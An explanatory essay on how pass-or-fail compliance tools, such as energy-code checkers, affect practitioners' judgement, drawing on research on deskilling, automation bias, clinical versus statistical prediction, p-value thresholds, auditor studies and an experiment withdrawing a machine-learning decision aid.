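# Compliance tools and professional judgement: what pass or fail scores do to practitioners' understanding

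## What compliance tools do and what judgement adds

A compliance tool is software or a structured form that checks work against a rule or standard and reports a score or verdict. Building designers use such tools to check their drawings against energy codes. Auditors, child protection workers, doctors and machine-learning teams have their own tools, and AI developers read safety test results from dashboards that work similarly. The tools save time and make decisions more uniform, but they may also leave their users less able to judge the work themselves.

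A designer in the United States who must show that a new shop meets the energy code can use COMcheck, a free tool that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built for the federal Department of Energy in 1997. According to the University of Illinois, its purpose is consistency, with a quick review for code officials and an easy check for designers. The designer describes the building's shell part by part. CMHA's *TEK 06-04B*, a technical note from the concrete masonry industry, lists the entries: the size of each roof, skylight and wall, how well each resists heat flow, and how much solar heat the windows let in. The software adds weather data for the location and shows a pass or a fail. If the shop passes and the client asks which entries decided the result, the designer may not be able to answer.

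A pass can conceal a trade-off. According to U.S. Department of Energy guidance, COMcheck allows trade-offs between parts of a new building's shell, so a good wall can make up for a poor window. For alterations to an existing building, it checks each part separately and shows pass or fail, with no percentage.

REScheck, the counterpart of COMcheck for houses, calculates trade-offs with a sum simple enough to do by hand. It multiplies the area of each part of the house by its U-factor (the rate at which heat passes through each unit of area) and adds up the results. The house passes if its total is no higher than the total for the same house built exactly to code. Suppose the code-built house has 200 square metres of wall with a U-factor of 0.35 and 40 square metres of window at 1.8, which gives 70 + 72 = 142. A designer who picks worse windows, at 2.2, and better walls, at 0.25, gets 88 +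 50 = 138 and a pass. That pass depends on the wall insulation. If the builder switches to a cheaper product that puts the walls at 0.30, the total rises to 148 and the house fails, even though the walls are still better than the code requires. A designer who understands the sum would warn the builder about this, but one who has seen only the word "pass" would have no reason to.

The pass line is the value at which a score changes from fail to pass, here 142. Professional judgement is a trained person's reasoned decision about a case, including whether the rule fits it. In the full simulations that engineers run for larger projects, much more detail is lost between the calculation and the verdict. Donn, of Victoria University of Wellington, complains that a model calculates 8,760 hourly energy balances but the compliance report contains only one annual figure.

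Compliance thinking means working to obtain a pass instead of working towards the purpose the pass should serve. It is a loose practitioners' phrase, not an established theory, and similar ideas appear under other names. The Better Buildings Partnership's *Design for Performance* blames a British "design-for-compliance culture" for the gap between buildings' intended and actual performance. Usable Buildings traces the same culture to rules that reward better predicted performance and ignore measured performance. The Actuaries Institute's *Thinking outside the box (ticking)* warns members against the temptation to treat a sign-off as routine. The phrase is therefore a fair label for a habit professionals recognise in themselves, but it is not evidence of how common the habit is or how it affects anyone's understanding.

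### Two ways to lose a skill

The designer's gap is partly in declarative knowledge, meaning definitions, facts and rules, such as what a U-factor is. It is more likely to be in procedural knowledge, the ability to apply them, such as working out which wall or window to change after a fail. Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects*, follow the psychologist John Anderson in treating procedural knowledge as growing out of declarative knowledge through use. A person learns the rules, tries them on problems, sees how the decisions turn out and adjusts.

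Experts also organise their knowledge differently from novices. In the research that Arnold and colleagues review, experts see large meaningful patterns where novices see separate items, spend longer analysing a problem before trying to solve it, and rely on fewer pieces of information. One study compared how expert and novice designers of computer interfaces connect the concepts of their field. The experts' concepts fell into clearly separate groups, while the novices drew more links, many of them weak. In building design, where a novice sees forty boxes on a form, an experienced designer sees a glass-fronted shop facing the afternoon sun and knows which few boxes to worry about.

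Filling in the forty boxes may not teach anyone how to assess the shop. This is the worry behind the term "deskilling". Arnold and colleagues, who study accountants, describe two routes to it, both from the theory of technology dominance that Arnold and Sutton put forward in 1998. The first is that professionals lose knowledge through disuse. For example, an auditor who once listed a client's risks from memory can no longer do so after years of choosing them from a menu. The second is that the knowledge never forms because the tool did the work from the start, as when a graduate who has only used the menu never learns to make the list. The second route is harder to spot because the graduate has no earlier performance to compare against and every file looks complete.

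Automation bias is the tendency to let a tool's output replace one's own search and checking. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes operators who become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a plan reviewer overlooks an uninsulated floor because the report showed no problems. A commission error is following the tool's output when it is wrong, as when a designer thickens every wall to fix a "fail" caused by a mistyped window area. Automation bias does not require deskilling, which is the loss of the ability to do the work without the tool. A competent person can make either error, but someone who has lost the skill is less likely to catch it.

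### The case for the score

This matters mainly because, on many kinds of tasks, people do not judge well without tools. The evidence for this is among the most consistent in social science.

In 1954 the Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The book asks a narrow question. Given the same facts about a person, who forecasts better: a professional who weighs them up in the head, or a formula? Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared the two. According to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the formula did as well or better in every one. (Meehl had scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

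Some of the formulas were very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois, counted how many were favourable, and used the count to predict whether the man would succeed on parole. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting which men would succeed and much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' forecasts of first-year students' marks with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and school grades. The counsellors had the same information plus an interview, a personality inventory, more test scores and an eight-page questionnaire about each student, but their forecasts were only as accurate as the equation's for women and were less accurate for men.

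The later literature is much larger and also tends to favour mechanical methods. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) gathered studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, 63 of the 136 studies favoured the mechanical method, 65 showed no real difference and 8 favoured the clinicians. (Grove and Meehl, summarising the same project before its full publication, had 64, 64 and 8.) A study counted as favouring one method only if that method led by a margin equivalent to 60% correct against 50%. The clinicians had an advantage in most of the studies because they had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. Grove and Meehl looked for a pattern in the eight exceptions that might show where clinicians excel, and found none. The clinicians' years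 of training and experience made little difference.

A good part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent, and often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. Kahneman and Klein consider Lewis Goldberg's 1970 study the most dramatic demonstration of this. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using a pool of 861 patients whom others had diagnosed independently. For each clinician, he then fitted an equation that estimated how much weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on. Each equation contained no knowledge beyond the clinician's own, so its whole advantage came from applying the clinician's policy the same way every time.

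The mathematician's version of the argument is short. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, takes all the cases whose recorded data are identical and writes *q* for the share of them in which the event happens. A forecaster gives each case a probability *p* and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between *p* and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The average penalty in the group is

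$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Nobody who sees only the recorded data can do better, on average, than to state the group's own rate. If the rate is 30%, a steady forecast of 0.3 costs 0.21 per case. A forecaster who swings at random between 0.1 and 0.5 has the same average forecast and pays 0.25. The extra 0.04 is the price of inconsistency.

People also pass up help that would improve their decisions. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, describe a simple and accurate equation for spotting reduced blood flow to the heart in emergency patients. When its use became optional in the emergency room that had tested it, doctors applied it to 2.8% of patients. In a bond-rating study, 2 of 91 auditors consistently used the aid they were offered. Sieck and Arkes also ran experiments in which people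 guessed a prospective juror's view on assisted suicide and could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. Participants seldom looked at the equation, were less accurate than it was, and greatly overrated their own accuracy. They consulted it more and judged better only when the experimenters gave them detailed feedback on their overconfidence. Removing a score to protect professional judgement will therefore probably lead to some wrong decisions that the score would have prevented.

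### What the formula leaves out

Recht thinks Meehl's comparison of professionals with statistical rules was set up, though not dishonestly, in a way that favoured the rules. It covers only questions with a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and it judges both sides by their average performance. Under those terms, a statistical rule is the best method almost by definition. Meehl himself gave the standard example of what those terms leave out. A table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. A person who knows about the leg will lower the forecast to near zero, while the table doesn't take injuries into account. Meehl accepted this and proposed recording when professionals declare a case to be different and how often they are right. If they still did worse than the table, he would ignore them.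 This is a good answer where someone keeps the record, but for rare failures there may be too few cases to keep one.

Meehl's result is also hard to apply to the designer's software. Recht separates mechanical rules in general, such as the income threshold for a tax credit, from actuarial rules, which rest on past outcomes. COMcheck is a mechanical rule, and it shares the great virtue of Goldberg's equations, since the same entries always produce the same verdict. But Meehl's evidence comes from comparing forecasts with what later happened, and a pass line chosen by rule-makers is not a forecast of anything until somebody makes that comparison. Consistency does not correct bad entries either. Stakeholders who contributed to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Performance Based Code Compliance Roadmap* (2021) named modellers' errors and imprecise simulation tools as the key reasons for wrong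 compliance results, and the authorities that receive submissions often lack the expertise to review them properly. It takes a person who knows what the answer ought to look like to catch a wrong entry or a building that the rule does not suit.

Kahneman, who studied the errors of intuition, and Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. They describe intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings up something stored in memory. In their view, it deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did. Stock pickers do not meet the first, because public information offers almost no valid cues. Feedback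 can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to check his hunches about who would develop typhoid. His hunches kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and so spread the disease himself.

A professional's judgement can be reliable in one part of a job and unreliable in another. Auditors, for example, may be expert with hard figures such as unpaid customer bills but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Professionals cannot rely on how confident they feel to tell the difference, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to clearly outperform people when the cues are too weak for people to find or use consistently, and when the task is so predictable that occasional lapses of attention are the main source of error. A good deal of professional work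 falls between these extremes, and people can learn the cues in it through practice.

Heat flow through a wall is highly regular, so designers should be able to become experts at predicting it. But Coley, an engineering professor at the University of Bath, observes that modellers rarely compare their results with the finished building. Coley suggests this as a reason why the 108 modellers questioned by Imam, Coley and Walker in *Are modellers literate* held such varied views about which inputs matter. The feedback modellers do get from the software is immediate and clear, but it covers only whether the design passes. If Kahneman and Klein are right about how skill forms, years of this feedback should produce designers who are very good at passing and no better at predicting how a building will behave. This inference from their theory needs testing.

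Practitioners' understanding matters because compliance tools need supervision. Populations change and statistical rules become outdated. Recht notes that medical risk scores may go unrevised for decades, although they lose their value within years. Kahneman and Klein agree that when an algorithm replaces human judgement, people must still monitor its performance and watch for changes in the conditions it was built for. They concede that automation bias makes this supervision hard to sustain. Recht adds that practitioners who defer to their software too often lose expertise. Meehl's evidence shows that a score can improve the immediate decision, but it does not measure how ten years of using the score affects the supervisor. It remains an open question when a tool that improves decisions also makes its supervisors less able to notice its failures.

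## Working out what a pass result shows

A designer whose shop has passed can find out what the pass is based on by working through six questions. These questions apply to any compliance tool, from an energy code checker to software that checks an AI system against the EU's AI Act. The tool's manual and the file of inputs are the places to look for answers, since the certificate seldom has them.

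1. What does the score measure, and in what units?
2. Who supplied the inputs, and did anyone check them against the real thing?
3. What does the calculation assume, and what does it leave out?
4. How does it combine the parts into one score?
5. Where is the pass line, and why is it there?
6. How far could the score move if someone repeated the test or changed a doubtful input?

If nobody can answer one of these, that is worth knowing too, because at that point the user is taking the pass on trust.

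### An energy code pass, taken apart

The house described earlier passed REScheck with a total of 138 against a pass line of 142. In metric units, the total means that 138 watts of heat escape through the walls and windows for every degree by which the inside is warmer than the outside. This is a property of the building's shell, so calculating how much energy the house loses also requires information about the climate and the household. Suppose a family keeps the house 10 degrees warmer than outdoors through a 200-day winter. The shell then loses 138 × 10 × 24 × 200 watt-hours, or about 6,600 kilowatt-hours. If another family keeps it 12 degrees warmer, the shell loses about 7,900 kilowatt-hours, although the pass result is the same.

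Full simulations do produce an annual energy figure, which makes it easier to mistake a compliance result for a forecast. Two consultants, Diamond and Das Bhaumik, explain the difference in *Model answer*, which they wrote to defend modellers after press coverage of the University of Bath survey. Calculations for Part L, the energy section of the Building Regulations, assume standard patterns of occupation instead of the real occupants' habits. They also omit "unregulated" loads, such as office computers, which the regulations do not cover. As a result, the compliance figure correlates poorly with the finished building's consumption, and Diamond and Das Bhaumik think most practitioners know this.

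If designers could enter their own forecasts of how people will behave, a developer could get a poor building through by promising frugal tenants. Fixed assumptions prevent this and let an official compare one building's fabric and equipment with another's. But they also mean the client can't use the compliance figure to budget for energy bills.

The inputs need a separate check. Donn wants compliance checkers to know whether an important value belongs to the product specified or is a generic default. Nobody can trace every entry in a large model, so it makes sense to start with the few that could change the result. In the REScheck example, a change of 0.05 in the walls' U-factor was enough to make the house fail, while the same change in the windows would add only 2 to the total and the house would still pass. The wall insulation is therefore the entry to check against the delivery note.

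Even with sound inputs, the result depends on the modeller and the software. Donn notes that papers since the 1980s have shown different people getting wildly different results from the same model. Odeh (2025), in *Mitigating the Building Energy Performance Gap*, compared several simulation tools on one case-study building and found that the gap between predicted and measured energy varied substantially between tools, even with identical inputs. A building that passes narrowly in one program might therefore fail in another.

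Donn also lists many factors that models leave out. City heat, wind between buildings and changes in temperature with height can alter energy performance by 20–30%, but compliance calculations often exclude them. Designers count on open windows for cooling without considering noise, insects, privacy or safety, any of which may lead occupants to keep the windows shut. If a householder switches off a noisy ventilation fan in an airtight house, the air may become unhealthy, and an annual energy score would not show this.

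The loss of detail bothers Donn more than any single omission. The 8,760 hourly energy balances become one annual index, and daylight simulations similarly reduce more than 4,000 hourly calculations to a single figure. The hourly results could show a client when the rooms will overheat or how often there will be glare, and Donn thinks discarding them during design would be unforgivable. Donn also thinks codes can demand too much detail. Some require a virtual light reading every 300 millimetres, or more than 33,000 readings on a floor of 50 by 60 metres, which Donn calls ridiculous.

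Donn proposes that compliance targets include at least a best-case and a worst-case operating scenario, as car makers give separate fuel figures for town and country driving. Suppose the limit is 100 kilowatt-hours per square metre and a design scores 95 under standard use. If careful operation would bring it down to 80 and careless operation would push it up to 130, the client learns that the pass depends on how people run the building, and can ask what makes the difference. Somebody would have to define the two scenarios, or designers would choose favourable ones. Donn accepts that such targets must be hard to game and easy to check, and that neither the targets nor the modelling methods are ready for this.

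According to Donn, most users find that models reliably show the scale of the difference between two designs, while most modellers agree that models do not predict actual performance. If that is right, the kind of pass line a code uses matters. REScheck compares the proposed house with a code-built version of the same house, so errors that affect both versions tend to cancel out. Errors do not cancel in this way when a code sets a fixed limit in kilowatt-hours per square metre.

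To forecast a building's energy use, British engineers use a different method, TM54, published by the Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE). The modeller replaces the standard assumptions about use with the hours, occupancy and equipment expected in that building, and includes the unregulated loads. The modeller then varies the inputs to see how much each affects the result, which is an estimate of consumption with no pass mark. Diamond and Das Bhaumik describe TM54 as the industry's method for predicting energy in use, but add that firms rarely do this kind of dynamic modelling for new homes. A home buyer will therefore usually have only the compliance figure.

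Once the building is open, a modeller can compare the simulation with meter readings, and this comparison has its own pass thresholds. In *Building energy simulation calibration accuracy and modelling complexity*, Peinturier and Wallom used two that ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends. Over twelve months, the net error must stay within 5%, and the typical monthly error must be below 15% of an average month's consumption. Both tests are needed to catch a bad model. If a building uses the same amount of energy every month, a model that is 20% too high for six months and 20% too low for the other six has no net error, but it fails the monthly test.

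Peinturier and Wallom studied three University of Oxford buildings and measured how much each type of input affected simulated energy use. They found that a 10% change in the schedules of use changes the result by about 1.7% in buildings where occupants drive consumption and by about 0.8% where technical processes do. Three buildings are too few to be sure, but assuming standard use probably distorts the figure for an office more than for a laboratory. Odeh warns that calibrating a model to past readings does not guarantee good predictions, and sees more promise in NABERS, an Australian rating system now used in Britain. NABERS sets an explicit performance target and then checks the occupied building, though its value depends on people keeping up the checks.

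### Averages and small samples

The other ways in which a pass can mislead are arithmetical. The numbers in the following three calculations are illustrative.

An inspector gives a building 98 for its structure, 97 for its wiring and 75 for fire safety. The average is 90, which just meets a pass mark of 90. Fire safety could fall to 70 and the building would still pass if the other two scores were 100. Averaging makes sense when a surplus in one part makes up for a shortfall in another, as with the walls and windows in REScheck, but good wiring doesn't help people find the fire exit. A minimum score for each part would solve this problem, although some buildings would then fail because of a harmless weakness.

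Suppose a contract requires a firm to complete at least 90% of its files correctly. A reviewer draws 100 files at random and finds 91 correct, so the firm passes. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 84% to 95% for the firm's true rate, so the true rate could be well below 90%. A firm that gets only 85% of its files right would pass this check about one time in ten. A much larger sample would narrow the interval but might not settle the question, since 910 correct files out of 1,000 give a range of about 89% to 93%.

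The third calculation concerns a perfect record. A safety device works in all 300 trials. If it really failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures would be

$$(1-0.01)^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

or about one in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, 300 clean trials therefore still allow a failure rate of about 1%. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials. If people use the device 100,000 times a year, a 1% rate means 1,000 failures.

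The last two calculations assume that the sampled cases resemble the ones that matter and do not influence each other. If the firm chose its own files, or all 300 trials were easy, the real uncertainty is larger than the calculated one, and the formulas can't be used to work out by how much.

### The same data on either side of a line

A pass line can stop even trained readers from taking all this into account and treating 89 and 91 as nearly the same result. The best evidence for this comes from experiments on scientists. In many fields, their pass line is a p-value of 0.05, and they call results below it "statistically significant". *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) defines a p-value as how often researchers would see data at least as extreme as theirs if there were no effect and every assumption of the analysis were correct. A p-value of 0.034 is about as surprising as five heads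 in a row. On that scale, 0.049 and 0.051 differ by less than a tenth of a coin toss, but only 0.049 counts as significant. The line goes back to a rule of thumb that the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested in 1925, according to Cabreros in *Science doesn't need to be so complicated*.

McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, tested how researchers read data on either side of the 0.05 threshold. They described a study of two groups of patients and gave each group's average survival in months after diagnosis. In one version, group A averaged 8.2 months and group B 7.5, with a p-value of 0.27. Other versions had a p-value below 0.05. They asked the researchers which group had lived longer on average, counting only the patients in the study. The answer is group A whatever the p-value, because 8.2 is more than 7.5.

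The respondents included the editorial board of *Psychological Science* and authors from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *American Economic Review*, according to a letter from McShane that Gelman (2016) published. Their answers still depended on whether the p-value was above or below 0.05. When it was above, they tended to deny a difference that was present in the data. The effect also appeared when they judged what was likely to happen to future patients and, more weakly, when they made hypothetical choices. *A weapon of math destruction* (2017), a linguistics blog post, quotes the paper's finding that undergraduates without statistical training were less likely to make these mistakes.

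One objection is that experts might have found the question too easy to be meant literally and answered the one they are usually asked, about significance. McShane and Gal reply that deciding whether 0.27 is below 0.05 is just as easy, so ease cannot explain why people answered one question rather than the other. They add that their point is that the mere presence of a p-value leads researchers to focus on significance. The reply is fair, but the objection still weakens the result on describing data. The results on judgements and choices are harder to dismiss, because respondents had to use the evidence to answer those questions.

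Statisticians did no better when McShane and Gal (2017), in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, put similar questions to people who had published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. In one question, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B, with a p-value of 0.025. Respondents had to say which drug they would take to maximise their own chance of recovery, or whether they were indifferent. A reader objected on Gelman's (2017) blog that a real patient would also consider side effects and price. Another pointed out that the question was only about recovery, on which the data favour Drug A.

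The p-value should not change the choice of drug. If about 390 people took each drug, those percentages give a p-value of 0.025 and a 95% interval for Drug A's advantage of about 1 to 15 percentage points. With about 210 people on each drug, they give a p-value of 0.10 and an interval of about −1.5 to 17.5. The smaller study leaves more doubt, but the best estimate is still 8 points in favour of Drug A, and a patient who has to pick one should still pick A. Yet the statisticians' answers differed depending on whether the p-value was below 0.05. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) suggests this is because sorting results into two categories encourages people to conclude that the results differ in kind.

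The journal printed four replies, from Don Berry, William Briggs, Andrew Gelman with John Carlin, and Eric Laber with Kerby Shedden. In *Some natural solutions to the p-value communication problem*, Gelman (2017) says scientists commonly take a p-value below 0.05 as strong evidence against "no effect" and one above 0.15 as evidence for it. Gelman and Carlin think the underlying mistake is using significance tests to avoid facing real uncertainty. They doubt that better teaching would help because, they say, "we've been teaching the wrong thing all too well". They also doubt that replacing p-values with confidence intervals would be enough, because people would still demand near-certainty from noisy data. Briggs, in *JASA*, offers a substitute for p-values and counts Laber and Shedden among those who defend p-values. In their rejoinder, McShane and Gal stress that measurements contain errors,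 samples are often modest, and effects are small and variable.

Other evidence of this "cliff effect", a sudden drop in confidence as a result crosses the line, is thinner. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) traces the term to Rosenthal and Gaito's study of 19 psychology researchers. It adds that later work relied heavily on psychologists and did not always publish the exact questions. Some studies found that readers of confidence intervals also sorted results into two groups, so printing an interval beside a compliance score may not stop people from looking only at whether the result passed.

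None of these respondents was checking a building, and they faced no consequences for being wrong. But they had more training in reading the number than most users of a compliance tool, and the threshold still affected them. The undergraduates' results suggest that the habit comes from learning to use the threshold. If the same is true of energy codes, a designer with twenty years of passes may be at least as prone to it as a beginner, although these studies did not test that.

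### What a pass line is good for

In *Time to Abandon Null Hypothesis Significance Testing*, McShane, Bradlow and colleagues (2023), prominent critics of the 0.05 significance threshold, want people to decide by weighing the costs, benefits and probabilities of the possible outcomes. But they allow that thresholds may be sufficient in certain specialised uses, such as industrial quality control. Checking buildings against a code has much in common with quality control, because an official applies a fixed test to many similar items and has to accept or reject each one.

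A shared pass mark makes results comparable. If every town applies the same test, a regulator can see whether more houses pass this year than last, or whether one builder fails far more often than others. The comparison holds only if the test stays the same, because a change in the software or its standard assumptions can look like a change in the buildings.

A fixed limit also makes a rule enforceable. Ioannidis (2019) points out that decisions in medicine and public health are normally yes or no, however uncertain the evidence. A building official likewise has to either grant a permit or refuse it. The official can easily defend a refusal when the total is 148 and the published limit is 142, but would find it much harder with only a feeling that the house will be cold.

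The other benefit is resistance to special pleading, the habit of finding reasons why one's own case deserves an exception. A researcher with a disappointing result can nearly always find such a reason, and so can a developer with a failing design. *P-Value Thresholds* therefore defends lines fixed in advance, and endorses a warning from Hardwicke and Ioannidis that dropping them may give bias "a free pass". But the protection is far from complete. Matthews (2026), reviewing ten years of argument over p-values, describes "p-hacking", a form of compliance thinking in which researchers massage the data and the analysis until the result is significant. *Statistical significance and its critics*, which also defends p-values, argues that reading one properly requires knowing how many tests the researchers ran and whether they searched the data for a significant result. Reading a design's pass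 result properly likewise requires knowing whether the designer reran the model until it passed.

Researchers also disagree about where to set the threshold. In 2018, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 for new discoveries, and estimated that findings that met the new threshold would be about twice as likely to hold up when repeated. Matthews recounts that critics called the new threshold as arbitrary as the old one and said researchers would need much larger studies or would miss more real effects. By the standard formula, a study needs about 70% more participants under the stricter threshold to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect. The American Statistical Association had advised in 2016 against basing scientific or policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Its 2021 task force still found significance tests valuable when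 people apply and interpret them properly.

Energy codes involve the same kind of choice. A stricter limit rejects more poor buildings, but it also raises costs and rejects some designs that would have worked well. When a designer asks why the limit is 142, a useful answer would include whether the rule-makers were more worried about approving poor buildings or rejecting good ones.

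## Checking whether practitioners can still work without the tool

A designer who can explain a pass with the manual and the input file open may still be unable to judge whether the next building is good until the software has checked it. The most direct way to find out is an unaided test, which measures how well practitioners do a task without the tool. Everyday work doesn't show this, because the finished files look complete whether or not the designer could have judged the building alone.

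### How to run an unaided test

Suppose a design firm wants to know whether its staff can still tell, without their checking tool, if a building's shell meets the energy code. The firm picks ten designs that none of them has seen, so that nobody can rely on remembering an earlier result, and a senior engineer works out the answers in advance. Each designer gets the drawings, the product data and a calculator, and writes down whether the design would pass, which two entries matter most, and what to change if it would fail. One or two designs should contain a planted mistake, such as a window area ten times too large, because catching such mistakes is much of what the firm needs human judgement for. Designers who have the code book at work should also have it in the test, or the test will partly measure how well they remember its tables.

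The cases should include simple and complex questions. A simple question might be which of two walls loses more heat. A complex one might be whether the design still passes if the client enlarges the west windows and pays for a better roof. Suppose that heavy and light users of the checker both get 90% of the simple questions right, but heavy users get 60% of the complex ones right and light users get 75%. If the firm asked only simple questions, it would see no difference between the two groups. Questions that are too hard also hide differences, because when everyone is guessing, skilled and unskilled people get similar scores.

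A score of 65% means little without a comparison, since designers may never have done better. The firm could compare its designers with similar people who do not use the tool, or with their own scores from before the tool arrived, and ideally both. If users' scores fall from 80 to 74 in a year while those of similar designers without the tool fall from 80 to 78, the tool explains at most about 4 of the 6 points. The strongest design assigns people to the tool at random rather than by a manager's view of who needs help.

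With little extra work, the test can include a second set of cases done with the tool, to show how much the tool adds. A firm should know this before it decides to limit the tool's use. Running several unaided rounds also takes little work, and helps distinguish rusty experts, who may recover within an hour, from people who never learned the skill and will need teaching.

### Auditors without their software

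Large audit firms use software that leads staff through the steps of an audit and, in some firms, suggests what to look for. In *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) tested auditors from three major international firms without such software. The auditors had to list the main business risks, such as a retailer's dependence on a single supplier, that were common to clients in an industry they knew. As Dowling and colleagues had predicted, auditors whose usual system gave them little help listed more of the relevant risks. Arnold and colleagues put the auditors' average experience at about six years and report that those from firms with restrictive systems, which fix the steps and leave the user little choice, did much worse.

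Listing risks from memory is a narrow test. An auditor who cannot recall a risk may still recognise it in a client's accounts, which is closer to the job. The study also tested auditors only once, so it cannot show that any of them used to know more. Dowling and colleagues call the study exploratory and its evidence preliminary.

Stuart and Prawitt's *Firm-Level Formalization and Auditor Performance on Complex Tasks* (2012) supports the advice to test at more than one level of difficulty. As Arnold and colleagues summarise it, the study compared auditors from two firms, one of which had much more formal procedures and left less room for independent judgement. The auditors did equally well on two simple tasks, but those from the more formal firm did significantly worse on two complex ones. A manager who tested only the simple tasks would have missed this difference.

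Neither study can show that software caused the difference, because audit firms also recruit different graduates, train them differently and serve different clients. Testing more auditors at each firm would not solve this, because if a firm with restrictive software also trains its staff by checklist, all its auditors will share that training. For comparing systems, one study has a sample of three and the other a sample of two. Weaker judgement could also have come first, since a firm that doubts its staff's judgement has a good reason to buy software that restricts it. Researchers could learn more by testing auditors before and after their firm changes systems and, on the same dates, testing auditors at a firm that keeps its old system.

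McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008) studied novices in *Use of knowledge management systems*, so differences between firms matter less. Some learned a task with a knowledge management system, a searchable store of an organisation's know-how, and others with manual materials. Arnold and colleagues report that the first group did better while they had the system and significantly worse after it was removed.

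Other summaries of the experiment differ. *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) first says that the system did not impede the learning of facts and rules and led its users to acquire different knowledge, but later lists the experiment among those that found deskilling or a drop in performance after the system was withdrawn. Arnold and Sutton helped to run the experiment, so their account of its main result deserves more weight, although they also proposed the theory that the result supports. Both versions could be true if the system's users learned things that the final test did not cover. Before basing a decision on this experiment, it is worth checking the original article to see what the test asked.

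### A randomised withdrawal

Bauer and colleagues ran an experiment that addresses causation, at least for beginners on an artificial task. They recruited 291 people in Britain through an online platform, and each made 60 investment decisions, in twelve puzzles of five rounds. In each round, a risky asset paid 4 units if the market was high and nothing if it was low, while a safe asset paid 2 either way. Four "experts" on the screen each gave an opinion about the market.

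The skill was working out which expert to believe. When the economy was good, Expert 1 was right 80% of the time and Expert 2 half the time. When it was bad, they swapped. The other two swapped in the same way between 65% and 38%. The economy stayed in one state throughout each puzzle, but participants learned which one only at the end, so they had to infer it from the early rounds. They saw the correct answer after every decision and could study a full table of results after every puzzle.

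In the first six puzzles, 149 randomly chosen participants also saw the prediction of a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time. The other 142 never had the model. Those who had it knew how accurate it was, that it had beaten other people at the task, and that understanding the experts would be useful later, but they were not told that they would lose it after the sixth puzzle. The table gives the share of decisions that earned the most money.

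| Group | First six puzzles | Last six puzzles | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the model | 60.2% | 65.1% | 62.7% |
| Had the model for the first six | 71.7% | 61.9% | 66.8% |

The model raised people's performance by 11.5 percentage points while they had it and left them 3.2 points behind after it was removed. With 30 decisions in each half, that is about three and a half more good decisions per person with the model, and about one fewer afterwards. By this count, the model was worth having even for people who would soon lose it. The balance would shift where a single unaided mistake has very serious consequences, and Bauer and colleagues give undetected money laundering and misdiagnosed disease as examples.

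The aided group had learned something. In their first puzzle without the model they chose correctly 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the unaided group in its first puzzle. But the unaided group had reached that level by its third or fourth puzzle, so six puzzles with the model taught people less than six without it would have. The gap between the groups shrank quite fast, from nearly 5 points in the seventh puzzle to about 1 point, by the researchers' estimate, in the twelfth.

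The 3.2-point gap is less certain than its p-value (below 0.01) suggests. The published figures are consistent with a test that treats every decision as a separate observation, although each person made 30 decisions in each half. People differ in ability, so such a test understates the uncertainty.

Bauer and colleagues think the damage comes from "blind" trust in the predictions, but participants overruled the model about a fifth of the time and would have earned more by always following it. As the puzzles went on, however, they learned to follow the model without learning how the puzzle worked. They overruled it less often and got no better at noticing when it was wrong.

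To test whether trust mattered, the researchers compared the 18 people (12.1% of the aided group) for whom the model's first prediction happened to be wrong with the rest of that group. The model was no less accurate for them afterwards, but they overruled it 25.9% of the time, against 20.4% for the rest. With the model, they did about as well as the others (69.2% against 72.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce). Without it, they did better than the others, at 65.4% against 61.4%, and matched the people who had never had it. Seeing the model make a mistake early seems to have kept them thinking for themselves.

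The result is appealing, but it comes from 18 people. Even if all their decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the 4-point difference would run from just below zero to about 8 points. The result gives firms a reason to try showing new users an early mistake and to measure the effect.

The experiment took participants 31 minutes on average, and their average age was 26. None of them had any prior skill at the puzzle, so the experiment is evidence about skills that never form, not about experts losing skills through disuse. Bauer and colleagues accept that their participants may resemble workers in routine jobs more than managers or other highly skilled professionals. The model gave a prediction about each case without explaining it, whereas many compliance tools show at least which part of a design failed.

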